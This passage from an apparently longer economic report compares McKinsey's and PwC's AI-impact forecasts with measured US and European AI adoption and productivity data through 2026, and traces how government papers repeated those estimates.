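Company and worker surveys disagree within Europe too. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares them for 2024 and finds that Slovenian companies reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian ones, while Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much. The companies may have had AI in systems their employees never saw. In some other places, workers reported a lot of use and companies reported little, perhaps because employees had started using chatbots on their own.

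A broader definition gives a still higher rate. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, October 2026) reported that 42% of small and medium-sized companies in an EU survey used AI or "algorithmic management", which covers software that helps managers set schedules or monitor performance. Some of this software contains no AI.

### How often employees use AI

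Figures from surveys of workers also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In November 2025, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35% said they had used it in the previous week, and 12% said they had used it every day.

Other surveys also found that daily use was uncommon in 2025. According to Allen, Gallup found in mid-2025 that 8% of workers used AI daily. In a December survey, 33% of workers who used generative AI did so daily. If 41% of all workers were users, that is about 14% of the workforce, close to the 12% above. Daily use is a better indicator of changes in how people work than the overall rate, because occasional users may save very little time.

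The next table matches each measure to the question it answers best. The entry for the 78% follows Allen, who considers the figure a good upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools.

| Question | Best measure | Latest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many American businesses use AI? | Census Bureau, firm-weighted | 25% (reported December 2026) | Few businesses reply, and "do not know" counts as no |
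| How many Americans work for a business that reports using AI in its operations? | Census Bureau, employment-weighted | 32% (winter 2025–26) | Respondents at large companies often don't know |
| How many Americans might have access to AI at work? | Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | 78% (November 2025) | Small sample and a broad list of technologies |
| How many Americans use generative AI in their jobs? | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% (November 2025) | Includes very occasional use |
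| How many Americans use generative AI at work every day? | Real-Time Population Survey | 12% (November 2025) | Leaves out other kinds of AI |
| How many EU companies use AI? | Eurostat, firm-weighted | 20% (2025) | Leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees |

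## Forecast adoption against measured adoption, overall and by industry

In 2018, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) forecast that about 70% of companies would use at least one type of AI by 2030, up from 33%. Both figures were shares of economic activity and included pilots. Adoption would have reached about 56% by the end of 2025 on a standard S-curve between them. Some surveys show adoption at or above that level, and others show it below.

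| American measure | Latest rate | Progress towards 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | 25%, reported December 2026 | Just over a third |
| Workers at businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | 32%, winter 2025–26 | Just under half |
| Workers at businesses whose staff use AI in their tasks (Census Bureau) | 41%, winter 2025–26 | Nearly 60% |
| Workers at companies that use large language models, according to executives | 54%, November 2025 | Just over three quarters |
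| Workers at companies that use any AI, according to executives | 78%, November 2025 | Already past it |

### Which measure is closest to MGI's

MGI's definition implies weighting businesses by output, so a simple count is the poorest match because it ignores their size. Weighting by employment is better but probably still gives too low a rate, because it gives too little weight to industries that produce more per employee. Allen compared five large industries and found the highest adoption in finance and professional services, which produce more per employee than the other service industries in the group.

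The Census Bureau's main question also covers only the previous two weeks, so it misses a company that finished a trial a month earlier. The 41% in the table comes from a second question, which covered six months and asked whether employees had used AI to help with their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that some companies used AI in a business function even though their employees didn't use it for tasks. The share of workers at companies with either kind of use must therefore be above 41%.

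The executives' survey is the most similar to MGI's own, because both gave managers a list of technologies that included robotics. At big companies, a general question about AI probably misses much of the use that a list would pick up. McElheran and colleagues, who used a Census survey with a list of five technologies, found that most very large firms already used at least one of them in 2017. When the Census Bureau asked about AI in general in the winter of 2025–26, only 50% to 60% of very large firms reported using it, even in information, professional services and finance. The two studies may define "very large" differently, but big companies are unlikely to have cut back on AI since 2017.

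The fairest figure for the United States is therefore somewhere between 54%, which counts only language models, and 78%, which counts everything on the executives' list, including some things many managers wouldn't call AI. That put US adoption at the end of 2025 either about level with MGI's path or well ahead of it.

MGI's forecast was for the whole world, though, which no survey of this kind covers. MGI expected rich countries to lead, so the global rate is probably lower than the American one. Even so, adoption looks likely to reach 70% by 2030 under MGI's loose definition, which counts even a single pilot.

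The official employment-weighted figures lead to a different verdict, that MGI was roughly right about the pace of adoption but wrong about the starting point. The measured American rate rose from 18% in 2017 to 32% in the winter of 2025–26, an increase of nearly four fifths, while MGI's path rises by about 70% over the same eight years. MGI's starting point was 33% for the whole world. Part of the difference in 2017 arises because MGI also counted pilots and office automation software. The comparison is loose because the Census Bureau changed its question in between, and if the new question misses more AI than the old one did, the true growth was faster.

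### How deeply companies use AI

MGI's forecast of absorption is harder to meet. MGI expected total absorption, which gives companies credit for partial use, to reach 48% by 2030. If 70% of companies adopted AI, the average adopter would have to be a little over two thirds of the way to full absorption.

American businesses were far from that in the winter of 2025–26. The Census Bureau asked companies whether they used AI in each of 15 business functions. Of those that used it in at least one, 57% used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, although MGI's 2018 collection of business uses included many in those areas, such as predicting demand.

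Employees' use was just as narrow. Nearly 65% of the businesses that reported generative AI use for work tasks limited it to one to three types of task, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Writing or editing was the most common, at 85%, followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

Few companies had used AI to replace employee tasks. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* includes national figures as well as state ones. Over six months, AI had replaced at least one employee task at 10% of the American businesses using it, and older software or equipment at 16%. Of the businesses that had replaced employee tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Just over half of the businesses using AI chose "none of the above" from a list of effects that also included helping employees with their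 existing work.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users relied on AI solely to help people with their tasks. This can't be a share of all businesses using AI if half of them reported none of the listed effects. It probably covers only businesses that reported some effect on tasks.

Executives themselves also seem to use AI lightly. Allen reports that 35% of respondents to the November 2025 survey, which produced the 78% adoption rate, used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Executives' use is a poor guide to how a call centre uses AI, but they would normally approve a larger investment.

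Full absorption is almost impossible to check now, partly because MGI's five categories of AI no longer match separate products. A single chatbot can read a photographed receipt, answer a question about it and draft a reply, so one subscription could cover computer vision, natural language and virtual assistants. A company might also have no use for one of the other two categories. McKinsey's 2026 survey implied that 39% of respondents were at organisations scaling AI across the business. That is slightly above the 35% full absorption MGI expected for 2030, but scaling one kind of AI is much easier than full absorption.

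### What lower absorption does to the $13 trillion

The Census figures allow a rough estimate of total absorption. Suppose the 57% of AI-using companies that use it in three or fewer functions average two, and the others average seven (both averages are invented). The average user then has AI in about four of the 15 functions, or 28%. If 70% of companies adopt AI by 2030 and use it no more widely than that, total absorption will be about 20%.

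MGI found that changing adoption and absorption by a tenth changed its estimate of the net gain by 1.4 percentage points. The next table applies that ratio to lower levels of absorption and leaves the rest of MGI's model unchanged.

| Average depth of use among adopters | Total absorption in 2030 | Net gain by 2030 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (implied by MGI's forecast) | 48% | 16% | $13 trillion |
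| 50% | 35% | 12% | $10 trillion |
| 28% (winter 2025–26) | 20% | 8% | $6 trillion |

If companies use AI no more deeply in 2030 than they did in the winter of 2025–26, MGI's model would produce about half of its headline gain.

The result in the last row is very rough because MGI tested a change of one tenth, and the row extends it to a fall of almost 60%. The same straight line would give a gain of 2% even if no company absorbed any AI, which makes no sense, so the true gain at low absorption is probably below the one in the table.

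The 28%, though, is probably too low. A plumber with two employees doesn't have 15 business functions. The Census figures for breadth count each business once, while MGI's absorption gives more weight to large ones. Companies also have four years left to find more uses. An error of several trillion dollars in either direction would not be surprising.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that companies performed better the more widely they used AI, whether the researchers measured functions, tasks or spending on operational changes. This doesn't prove that wider use caused the better results, because successful companies can also afford to experiment more.

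### Which industries lead now

MGI's 2017 ranking was right about information and finance, but wrong, or at least out of date, about several other industries.

| Industry | Position in MGI's 2017 ranking | American businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information, which includes telecoms and software | High tech and telecoms near the top | 39.7% (May 2026) |
| Finance and insurance | Near the top | 33.9% (May 2026) |
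| Professional services | Lower half | About 33% (December 2025) |
| Education | Near the bottom | Among the four highest sectors (winter 2025–26) |
| Retail | Around the middle | About 14% (May 2026) |
| Manufacturing | Car makers near the top | About 12% (December 2025) |
| All industries | | 19.8% (May 2026) |

Professional services include lawyers, accountants, engineers and advertising agencies. The education figure covers private businesses, such as tutoring companies, and not state schools.

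In 2017, the leading sectors planned the largest increases in AI spending, so MGI expected their lead to grow. Finance's adoption rate did grow faster for a while, rising by 127% in the year to September 2025 under the Census Bureau's old question, against a median of 76% for the five industries in Allen's comparison. Its growth then slowed, and the Bureau found no significant change in either finance or information between December 2025 and May 2026.

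Generative AI probably explains the rise of professional services and education. Much of their work is writing, looking things up and reading documents, the three tasks employees most often use generative AI for.

Robots explain some of the fall in manufacturing because they raised its starting point. McKinsey counted physical robots as AI in its 2018 survey, and they were far more common in the automotive industry than elsewhere. A car plant with welding robots could therefore rank near the top without using much machine learning. The Census Bureau's question doesn't list technologies, and a plant manager may well think of the same robots as ordinary machinery.

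Manufacturing's rate was already low before the Census Bureau changed its wording in November 2025, so the change does not explain it. The old question asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which ought to have suited factories better than offices. Estimated from the size of the jump in each industry, the rates under the old question were about 23% for professional services and 5% for manufacturing. The ratio between the two fell from nearly five to less than three after the change.

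Company size matters more. MGI gave large car makers a large weight, whereas the Census count gives a machine shop the same weight as a large car maker. The workers' survey, which isn't affected by this, puts manufacturing much closer to the average. According to Allen, the share of manufacturing workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by 14.5 percentage points, or about 58%, in the year to November 2025. That implies a rate of nearly 40%, close to the 41% for all workers but well below the 63% in finance and 62% in professional services.

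Some of the change also comes from how industries are classified. American statistical agencies classify drug companies as manufacturers and life sciences laboratories as professional services, although many people would consider both part of health care and both probably use AI heavily.

No survey has asked the same companies about both MGI's list and generative AI alone, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the change in the ranking. Most likely, generative AI moved the office industries up, while robots and the weighting account for much of the drop in manufacturing.

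### Whether the AI that spread was the AI in the forecast

In the winter of 2025–26, employees used some form of AI in their tasks at 22.6% of American businesses and generative AI at 20.8%, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Employees therefore used generative AI at about nine out of ten businesses where they used any AI.

Older kinds of AI are more visible in the executives' survey. Companies using some form of AI employed 78% of workers, while those using language models employed 54%. The 24-point difference represents workers at companies that used other kinds of AI, such as fraud detectors or warehouse robots, but not language models. MGI was considering these older technologies in 2017, and they evidently spread too.

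Two of MGI's five categories, natural language and virtual assistants, roughly describe what a chatbot does. But MGI had not expected technology to understand language as well as the median person before 2027. In its adoption model, companies adopted AI mainly because they had strong digital capabilities and because their rivals had it, whereas a company needs little digital capability or pressure from rivals to sign up for a chatbot.

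McKinsey's surveys also suggest that the older technologies were not spreading as the model predicted. Reported adoption was 50% in both 2020 and 2022, while the model implied a rise of about three points a year. Adoption rose sharply only when generative AI arrived. If it does reach 70% of companies by 2030, much of the increase will be due to a product that did not exist when MGI built its model.

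A fair defence of MGI's 70% is that a 12-year forecast has to allow for inventions nobody can name yet, and that extrapolating from earlier technologies does this implicitly. This argument supports the industry ranking and the estimates of value less well, because a tool for writing and searching brings different savings from a machine that inspects car parts.

### How well companies predicted their own use

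MGI had to forecast 12 years ahead, and businesses have had trouble predicting their own use of AI even six months ahead. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey from 2023 to 2026 to compare the AI use businesses expected with what businesses reported six months later.

Businesses at first expected AI adoption to grow faster than it did. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. Adoption then briefly grew faster than businesses expected, before expected and actual adoption came close together. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

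Highfill and Samuels interpret this as a learning curve, with companies gradually getting better at judging what they could use AI for. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the paper by its publisher, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the predictions were within two percentage points of actual use on average. For most of the period, fewer than one business in ten used AI, so an error of that size is large relative to actual use. If 5% of businesses use AI, for example, an error of two points is 40% of the true rate.

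The evidence of learning is also limited. The wording changed in November 2025, so expectations from before the change are not directly comparable with results from after it. The recent close match therefore rests on very few comparisons, and Highfill and Samuels say they need a longer series to confirm the trend. The latest Census figure is evidence against learning, since adoption was again higher than businesses had predicted.

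Accuracy also varied greatly between industries. At the end of 2025, when expected and actual AI use matched nationally, businesses in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their use would grow. Matching totals can also hide many individual errors. If 100 businesses expect to adopt AI and don't, while another 100 adopt it unexpectedly, the totals still match. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22% of American businesses didn't know whether they would be using AI in six months. The published rates count them as not expecting to use it, so adoption will exceed expectations if enough of them adopt it.

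### Whether early adopters got what they wanted

Highfill and Samuels also asked whether companies' reasons for adopting AI matched what later happened in their industries. In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau had asked companies that used AI between 2016 and 2018 why they used it. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of a process, to upgrade outdated processes, to automate tasks done by workers, and to expand the range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels compared each industry's reasons with official data on its output, inputs and total factor productivity (TFP).

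| Reason for using AI | What happened in industries where the reason was relatively common |
|---|---|
| Expanding goods or services | Faster growth in TFP and labour productivity |
| Automating workers' tasks | More use of capital and fewer bought-in services, but no significant fall in labour's contribution to growth |
| Improving quality or upgrading processes | Some significant changes, with no clear link to the reason |

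AI use was also associated with more intensive research and development. Highfill and Samuels suggest that companies may have been planning changes that had not yet appeared in the output data.

The first row of the table mildly supports MGI's forecast that about $6 trillion of the gain would come from new and better products. The second row gives less support to its forecast that a larger part, about $9 trillion, would come from machines taking over existing work. But the researchers warn that their data are coarse and that some of the results may not be robust.

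A more basic reason for caution is that only 3.2% of companies used AI between 2016 and 2018, according to the same 2019 survey. Even if all of them had achieved what they wanted, so few companies could hardly have changed the productivity of a whole industry unless they were very large. Industries that were busy launching new products may already have been growing more productive when some of their companies tried AI.

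## Whether productivity has risen as forecast

Between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses grew by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% over the previous twelve years. The increase of 0.8 percentage points is close to what the consultancies expected from AI. In 2017, MGI forecast that automation would add 0.8 to 1.4 points a year. Its 2018 forecast and PwC's best scenario for 2035 were both roughly one point. But the faster growth began before companies made much use of generative AI, and in the largest surveys of companies, AI's estimated contribution was only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year.

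### Labour productivity and TFP since 2017

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | Nearly 3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | About 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The rates for 1995 to 2004 and for the years since mid-2022 are from University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026). The others are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover businesses outside farming.

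Recent productivity growth is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the 2010s, but 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947. AI may only be maintaining the historical rate, a baseline problem that PwC acknowledged in 2017.

Productivity growth has barely increased in manufacturing, from 0.1% a year before the end of 2019 to 0.3% since. MGI had rated predictable physical work as the most automatable type, so factories should have been among the first to gain.

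Revisions can also be as large as the effect economists are looking for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points below its revised figure. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau had lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity for those years. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist who writes as aleximas had seen no sign of AI in the national figures but changed position in March 2026 because of a large upward revision.

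British productivity, measured as output per worker, has picked up since early 2024. In November 2026, the Bank of England considered three explanations, including AI. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Bank found evidence of only a modest contribution from AI, and that productivity in the sector best placed to benefit had not risen sharply.

Economists disagree about whether American total factor productivity (TFP) has risen too. Syverson writes that it follows the same pattern as labour productivity. Axios (2026) reported that Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that TFP had changed little and that companies were getting more output from buildings and machines they already had. For example, if a hotel fills 80 rooms instead of 60 with the same staff, its output per hour rises by a third, even though the way it is run has not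 improved.

Syverson and Tedeschi could both be right, because Syverson compares the period since mid-2022 with the 2010s, while Tedeschi set out mainly to explain the past year's rise in labour productivity. Measures of TFP also differ in whether they remove the effect of using existing capacity more fully, as when hotels fill more rooms or factories run longer shifts. The disagreement matters for the forecasts because gains of this kind stop once capacity is fully used, whereas MGI expected gains to continue for decades.

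### Why faster growth doesn't point to AI

The timing is the simplest reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. ChatGPT was not released until that November. Americans were also changing jobs and starting companies at an unusual rate as the pandemic ended, which could have raised productivity by moving people into work that suited them better. Syverson concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause, but could be contributing by now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes.

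Comparing industries is a better test than comparing dates, because if AI raised productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to national productivity growth (its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked) in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used AI more, but there were so few sectors that the link could easily be due to chance.

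Retail weakens the correlation because its productivity accelerated a great deal despite low AI use, and the correlation more than doubles without it. Syverson admits that leaving retail out is statistically risky. Doing so also removes the clearest sign in the data that something other than AI has raised productivity.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used quarterly industry data up to mid-2025. It found that productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where AI adoption was ten percentage points higher. But adoption explained less than 3% of the differences between industries in how much their contributions to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s.

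The first answer is too large to be mainly the effect of AI. If AI adoption by an extra tenth of an industry's companies made the whole industry grow two points faster, each adopter would have to become about 20% more productive every year, or 10% if adopters were twice the average size. No survey of companies has found gains close to that.

A likelier explanation is that the industries that took up AI were already growing faster. Tedeschi found that their lead predates the pandemic. Bass and Leukhina (2025), in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, found that productivity also grew faster in industries with more college graduates, and software companies and banks employ many graduates whether or not they use AI. In both studies, the link with AI is weak when each industry is compared with its own past, which removes such lasting differences.

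### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise output in two ways that are easy to confuse. Companies that use it may produce more with the same staff, which is what the consultancies forecast. Building data centres also creates work for electricians and sales for equipment makers, whether or not anyone uses the servers productively.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates only the second effect. It uses FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending equalled 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't count towards American output.

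The boom in AI companies' shares made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, the building and the share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman's estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI. He believes these gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The 0.6% should not be counted towards MGI's or PwC's forecasts, because it comes from extra demand. If the boom ends and the share gains disappear, Furman expects growth to be about half a point lower in the first year.

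Some of it may nevertheless be included in the productivity figures. If employment rose by about as much as unemployment fell, extra workers account for roughly half of the additional output. The rest must come from longer hours or more output per hour. If it all came from output per hour, it would add a little over 0.1 points a year to measured productivity growth, about as much as executives attribute to using AI. Another reason to expect such an effect, given in the newsletter incprodmonitor's *Higher U.S. Productivity Growth*, is that building data centres takes a lot of capital and little labour.

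Quarterly figures look more dramatic. According to Axios, Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to the 2.1% annualised growth of early 2026, but only 0.14 points in the previous quarter, when companies imported more hardware. An annualised rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace lasted all year, so the 0.73 points amounts to less than 0.2% of GDP. That is compatible with Furman's estimate, although the Fed economists also counted software and power infrastructure.

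### What executives say AI has done so far

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Barrero and colleagues asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their own companies over the past three years. In the March 2026 revision of the study, 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.29%, which is about 0.1% a year.

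The same executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected 2.25%, or 0.75% a year, just below the bottom of MGI's 2017 range. American employees expected 0.9% over the three years. They also thought AI would add jobs at their companies, while executives thought it would remove some.

British companies have since given a slightly higher figure. Heaton reports that firms in the Bank of England's regular survey estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, which the Bank converts to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. The same survey supplied the British answers to Barrero and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it is nearly a year more recent.

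American finance chiefs were more positive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, who credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025. The researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employee numbers, and calculated productivity from those answers. This gave smaller gains of about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

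A finance chief could honestly give both answers. Suppose AI saves a company's staff 1.8% of their time, but headcount stays the same and sales rise by only 0.4%. Revenue per employee then rises by only 0.4%, even though staff are working faster. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects later sales and better quality that revenue doesn't yet capture. Executives could also be overestimating the time saved, a possibility that McKinsey's surveys raise too.

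Little of the calculated gain came from buying more equipment, so Baslandze and colleagues class most of it as a form of TFP. The gain was largest where companies had adopted AI to develop products or reach customers. Measuring it by revenue overstates it, however, because some of the extra sales are taken from rivals. Applying the 71% deduction that MGI made for this would leave less than a quarter of a percentage point.

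### Wages and hours in Denmark

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) checked workers' survey answers against official records of their pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to be especially useful, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots. Users saved 3% of their time on average, but neither their pay nor their hours had changed noticeably, and the study ruled out effects larger than 1%.

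*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the March 2026 update, reaches the same conclusion with a looser limit of 2%. It uses a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and pay records up to December 2024. Even daily chatbot users, and workers whose employers encouraged and paid for chatbots, earned no more than comparable non-users.

This is good evidence about pay but only indirect evidence about productivity. The researchers had records of company finances only up to 2022, so they couldn't see whether employers sold more. Employers may have kept the gains, or workers may have produced better work at the same pay. In the United States, the share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, so productivity there could also rise without a matching rise in wages.

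Hours didn't fall, because 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks for their employer. Whether output rose therefore depends on what those tasks were worth. Some were new tasks that chatbots created, such as checking the answers they gave.

The update also found that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and that the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Those who moved were too few to affect the average. The records end before AI agents came into common use, so the study doesn't cover 2025 or 2026.

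### From faster coding to finished software

AI's effect is easiest to count in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Releasing a program also involves deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. If *s* is the share of the work that consists of writing code, and code takes 1/2.8 as long as before, then:

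releases compared with before = 1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

If coding is 36% of the work (*s* = 36%), releases rise by 30%, so the two results are consistent. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. To exceed that limit, AI would also have to speed up the testing and the decisions.

The next table follows the gain from there to the whole economy. The 36% comes from the calculation above, and the other two shares are invented.

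| Stage | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | – | 180% |
| Releasing software | Writing code is 36% of the work | 30% |
| Output of the companies that employ the programmers | Software development is 20% of their work | 5% |
| Output of the whole economy | These companies produce 10% of it | 0.5% |

The gain shrinks from 180% to 0.5% even though nothing goes wrong at any stage. The lower rows also depend on the assumption that an extra release is worth as much as an earlier one. If customers don't download more software, some of the new releases are probably worth little.

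This calculation can understate AI's effect because it considers one task at a time. If AI did for sales, accounting and customer service what it has done for programming, the gains would add up. But the 180% belongs in the first row, and a forecaster who applies a single-task experiment's result directly to national output skips the other three rows.

### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

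In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This contrast became known as the Solow paradox, and Fortune (2026) reports that commentators are now applying his remark to AI. American productivity growth did rise to nearly 3% a year, but only from 1995.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed the *productivity J-curve* to explain such delays. A new technology that many industries can use also requires investment that statisticians don't record, such as training staff and redesigning their work. Electric motors are the classic case. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that factories had arranged their machines around belts driven by one large central engine, and gained fully from electricity only when they rebuilt around it.

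An imaginary furniture maker has 100 employees. For a year, five of them stop making chairs and work out how the company should use AI.

| Stage | Employees making chairs | Chairs made | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| While five redesign the work | 95 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 106 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the middle row because statisticians don't count a better way of working as output, though they would have counted a new workshop if the five had built one. In the last row productivity rises by almost 12%. This overstates the improvement, because statisticians attribute the whole gain to that year's workers even though the company is now benefiting from the earlier investment. On a chart, the dip followed by the rise looks like the letter J.

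Syverson writes that the dip in measured productivity could last well over a decade for some earlier technologies, with measurement errors adding up to 10% or more. Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of a similar dip in Denmark, where employers have invested in training and oversight without a visible result.

The American figures fit the theory less well. The dip should hold measured growth down while companies are investing, but growth has been faster since 2022 than in the 2010s. Either something else has more than offset the dip, or the rising part of the J-curve has already begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Stanford AI expert argued for the latter explanation in February 2026. Syverson, who helped develop the theory, thinks it is too early to know where the economy is on the curve.

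The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. Baslandze and colleagues note that Brynjolfsson and others were already calling AI a repeat of the Solow paradox in 2017. That was nine years ago, one year more than the gap between Solow's remark and the boom of 1995. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. The release is a fair starting point for judging generative AI, but MGI and PwC made their forecasts for 2030 before it.

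### How to tell a delay from a failed forecast

A long enough delay would make the 2030 forecasts wrong. If AI has raised output by 1% by the end of 2026, which is more than most executives report, it would have to add about 3.5% a year for the next four years to reach MGI's 16% by the end of 2030. That is faster than American productivity grew from all causes in the boom of 1995 to 2004. The J-curve could still support the belief that AI matters a great deal, but hardly the 2030 date. A delay matters less for MGI's 2017 productivity estimate because it runs to 2065.

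American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% in the three years to about the end of 2028, so the gains they report then will test whether large gains are coming at all. If they report a gain near 2%, the benefits were merely late. If they again report a few tenths of a percent and again expect 2% over the next three years, their expectations are a poor guide.

The gains should also spread to more industries. Çakır Melek and Miller found that from late 2022 to mid-2025, the weakest industries, which make up about 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance to productivity growth. Growth in the 2010s was slower but more evenly shared. Gains from a new technology normally start in a few industries, so this pattern isn't yet evidence against AI's effect on productivity. It would be by 2030 if adoption had kept rising and the same few industries still produced all the growth.

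A slowdown in data centre construction would help to separate the two effects of AI. If productivity kept growing at over 2% a year while construction fell, extra demand could no longer explain the growth. A comparison with Europe could also help. In the 1990s the United States adopted computers faster than Europe and pulled ahead in productivity, and incprodmonitor predicts another American lead if AI follows the same course. Such a lead would be stronger evidence if it were largest in the industries that use AI most.

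The last piece of evidence is how companies spend their AI budgets. According to the J-curve theory, productivity rises only after companies make the hidden investment of reorganising work, and a company that has only bought chatbot subscriptions hasn't made it. Baslandze and colleagues found that small companies spent most of their AI budgets on running costs such as subscriptions, while large ones also paid to adapt the tools to their needs. If the theory is right, productivity should accelerate first at the large companies, and by more than the difference in adoption rates would explain.

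## How the estimates were used, and the interests behind them

MGI's estimate of $13 trillion and PwC's of $15.7 trillion became standard figures in government papers, bank research and the press long before anyone could check them against productivity statistics. Many people who repeated them kept a qualifier such as "could" or "up to", but few included the explanation of what the numbers meant.

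### In government papers

Governments received the $13 trillion estimate in a paper with a United Nations agency's name on the cover. The agency, ITU, published MGI's paper with a foreword by its Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, and a disclaimer that ITU did not endorse the content. In the second chapter, MGI wrote that it wanted to offer a way of simulating AI's effects "rather than producing specific forecasts". The executive summary left this out, but it did include the qualifier "could potentially" and a footnote explaining that "70 percent of companies" meant a share of economic activity.

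Szczepański (2019), in *Economic impacts of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a briefing for the European Parliament, left out the footnote and wrote that around 70% of companies would adopt AI. He kept PwC's "up to" and MGI's "may", and included the views of sceptical economists, but omitted PwC's warning that its result was not a growth prediction. He also presented Accenture's forecast for twelve countries as a forecast for global growth. He put those countries' share of world output at "more than 0.5 %", although the United States alone produces about a quarter of world output.

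The briefing paper *Artificial Intelligence*, hosted on a Taiwanese government website, opens with the claim that AI's potential effect on GDP "cannot be overestimated". It quotes PwC's estimate correctly, including the $114 trillion baseline. It then puts MGI's 16% next to PwC's 14% as if they were comparable, although MGI's gain is smaller when both are measured against the same baseline.

The summary of the Australian government's *Australia's AI action plan* begins "It has been estimated" and puts AI's contribution at more than $20 trillion by 2030, without naming a source. PwC's figure was worth about that much in Australian dollars when the plan appeared in 2021, so this is probably the same estimate. If so, the plan changed PwC's "up to" to "more than", presenting an upper limit as a minimum.

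The firms sometimes supplied governments directly. McKinsey prepared *Digitization, AI, and the Future of Work* (2017) for a European Union summit in Tallinn. PwC used its own $15.7 trillion estimate in *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to writing national AI strategies, which dropped the words "up to" but kept "potential". Computer Weekly's *AI estimated to provide 10% boost to UK GDP by 2030* covered a British government report based on PwC's research. Readers who saw similar figures from PwC and the government might have thought one confirmed the other.

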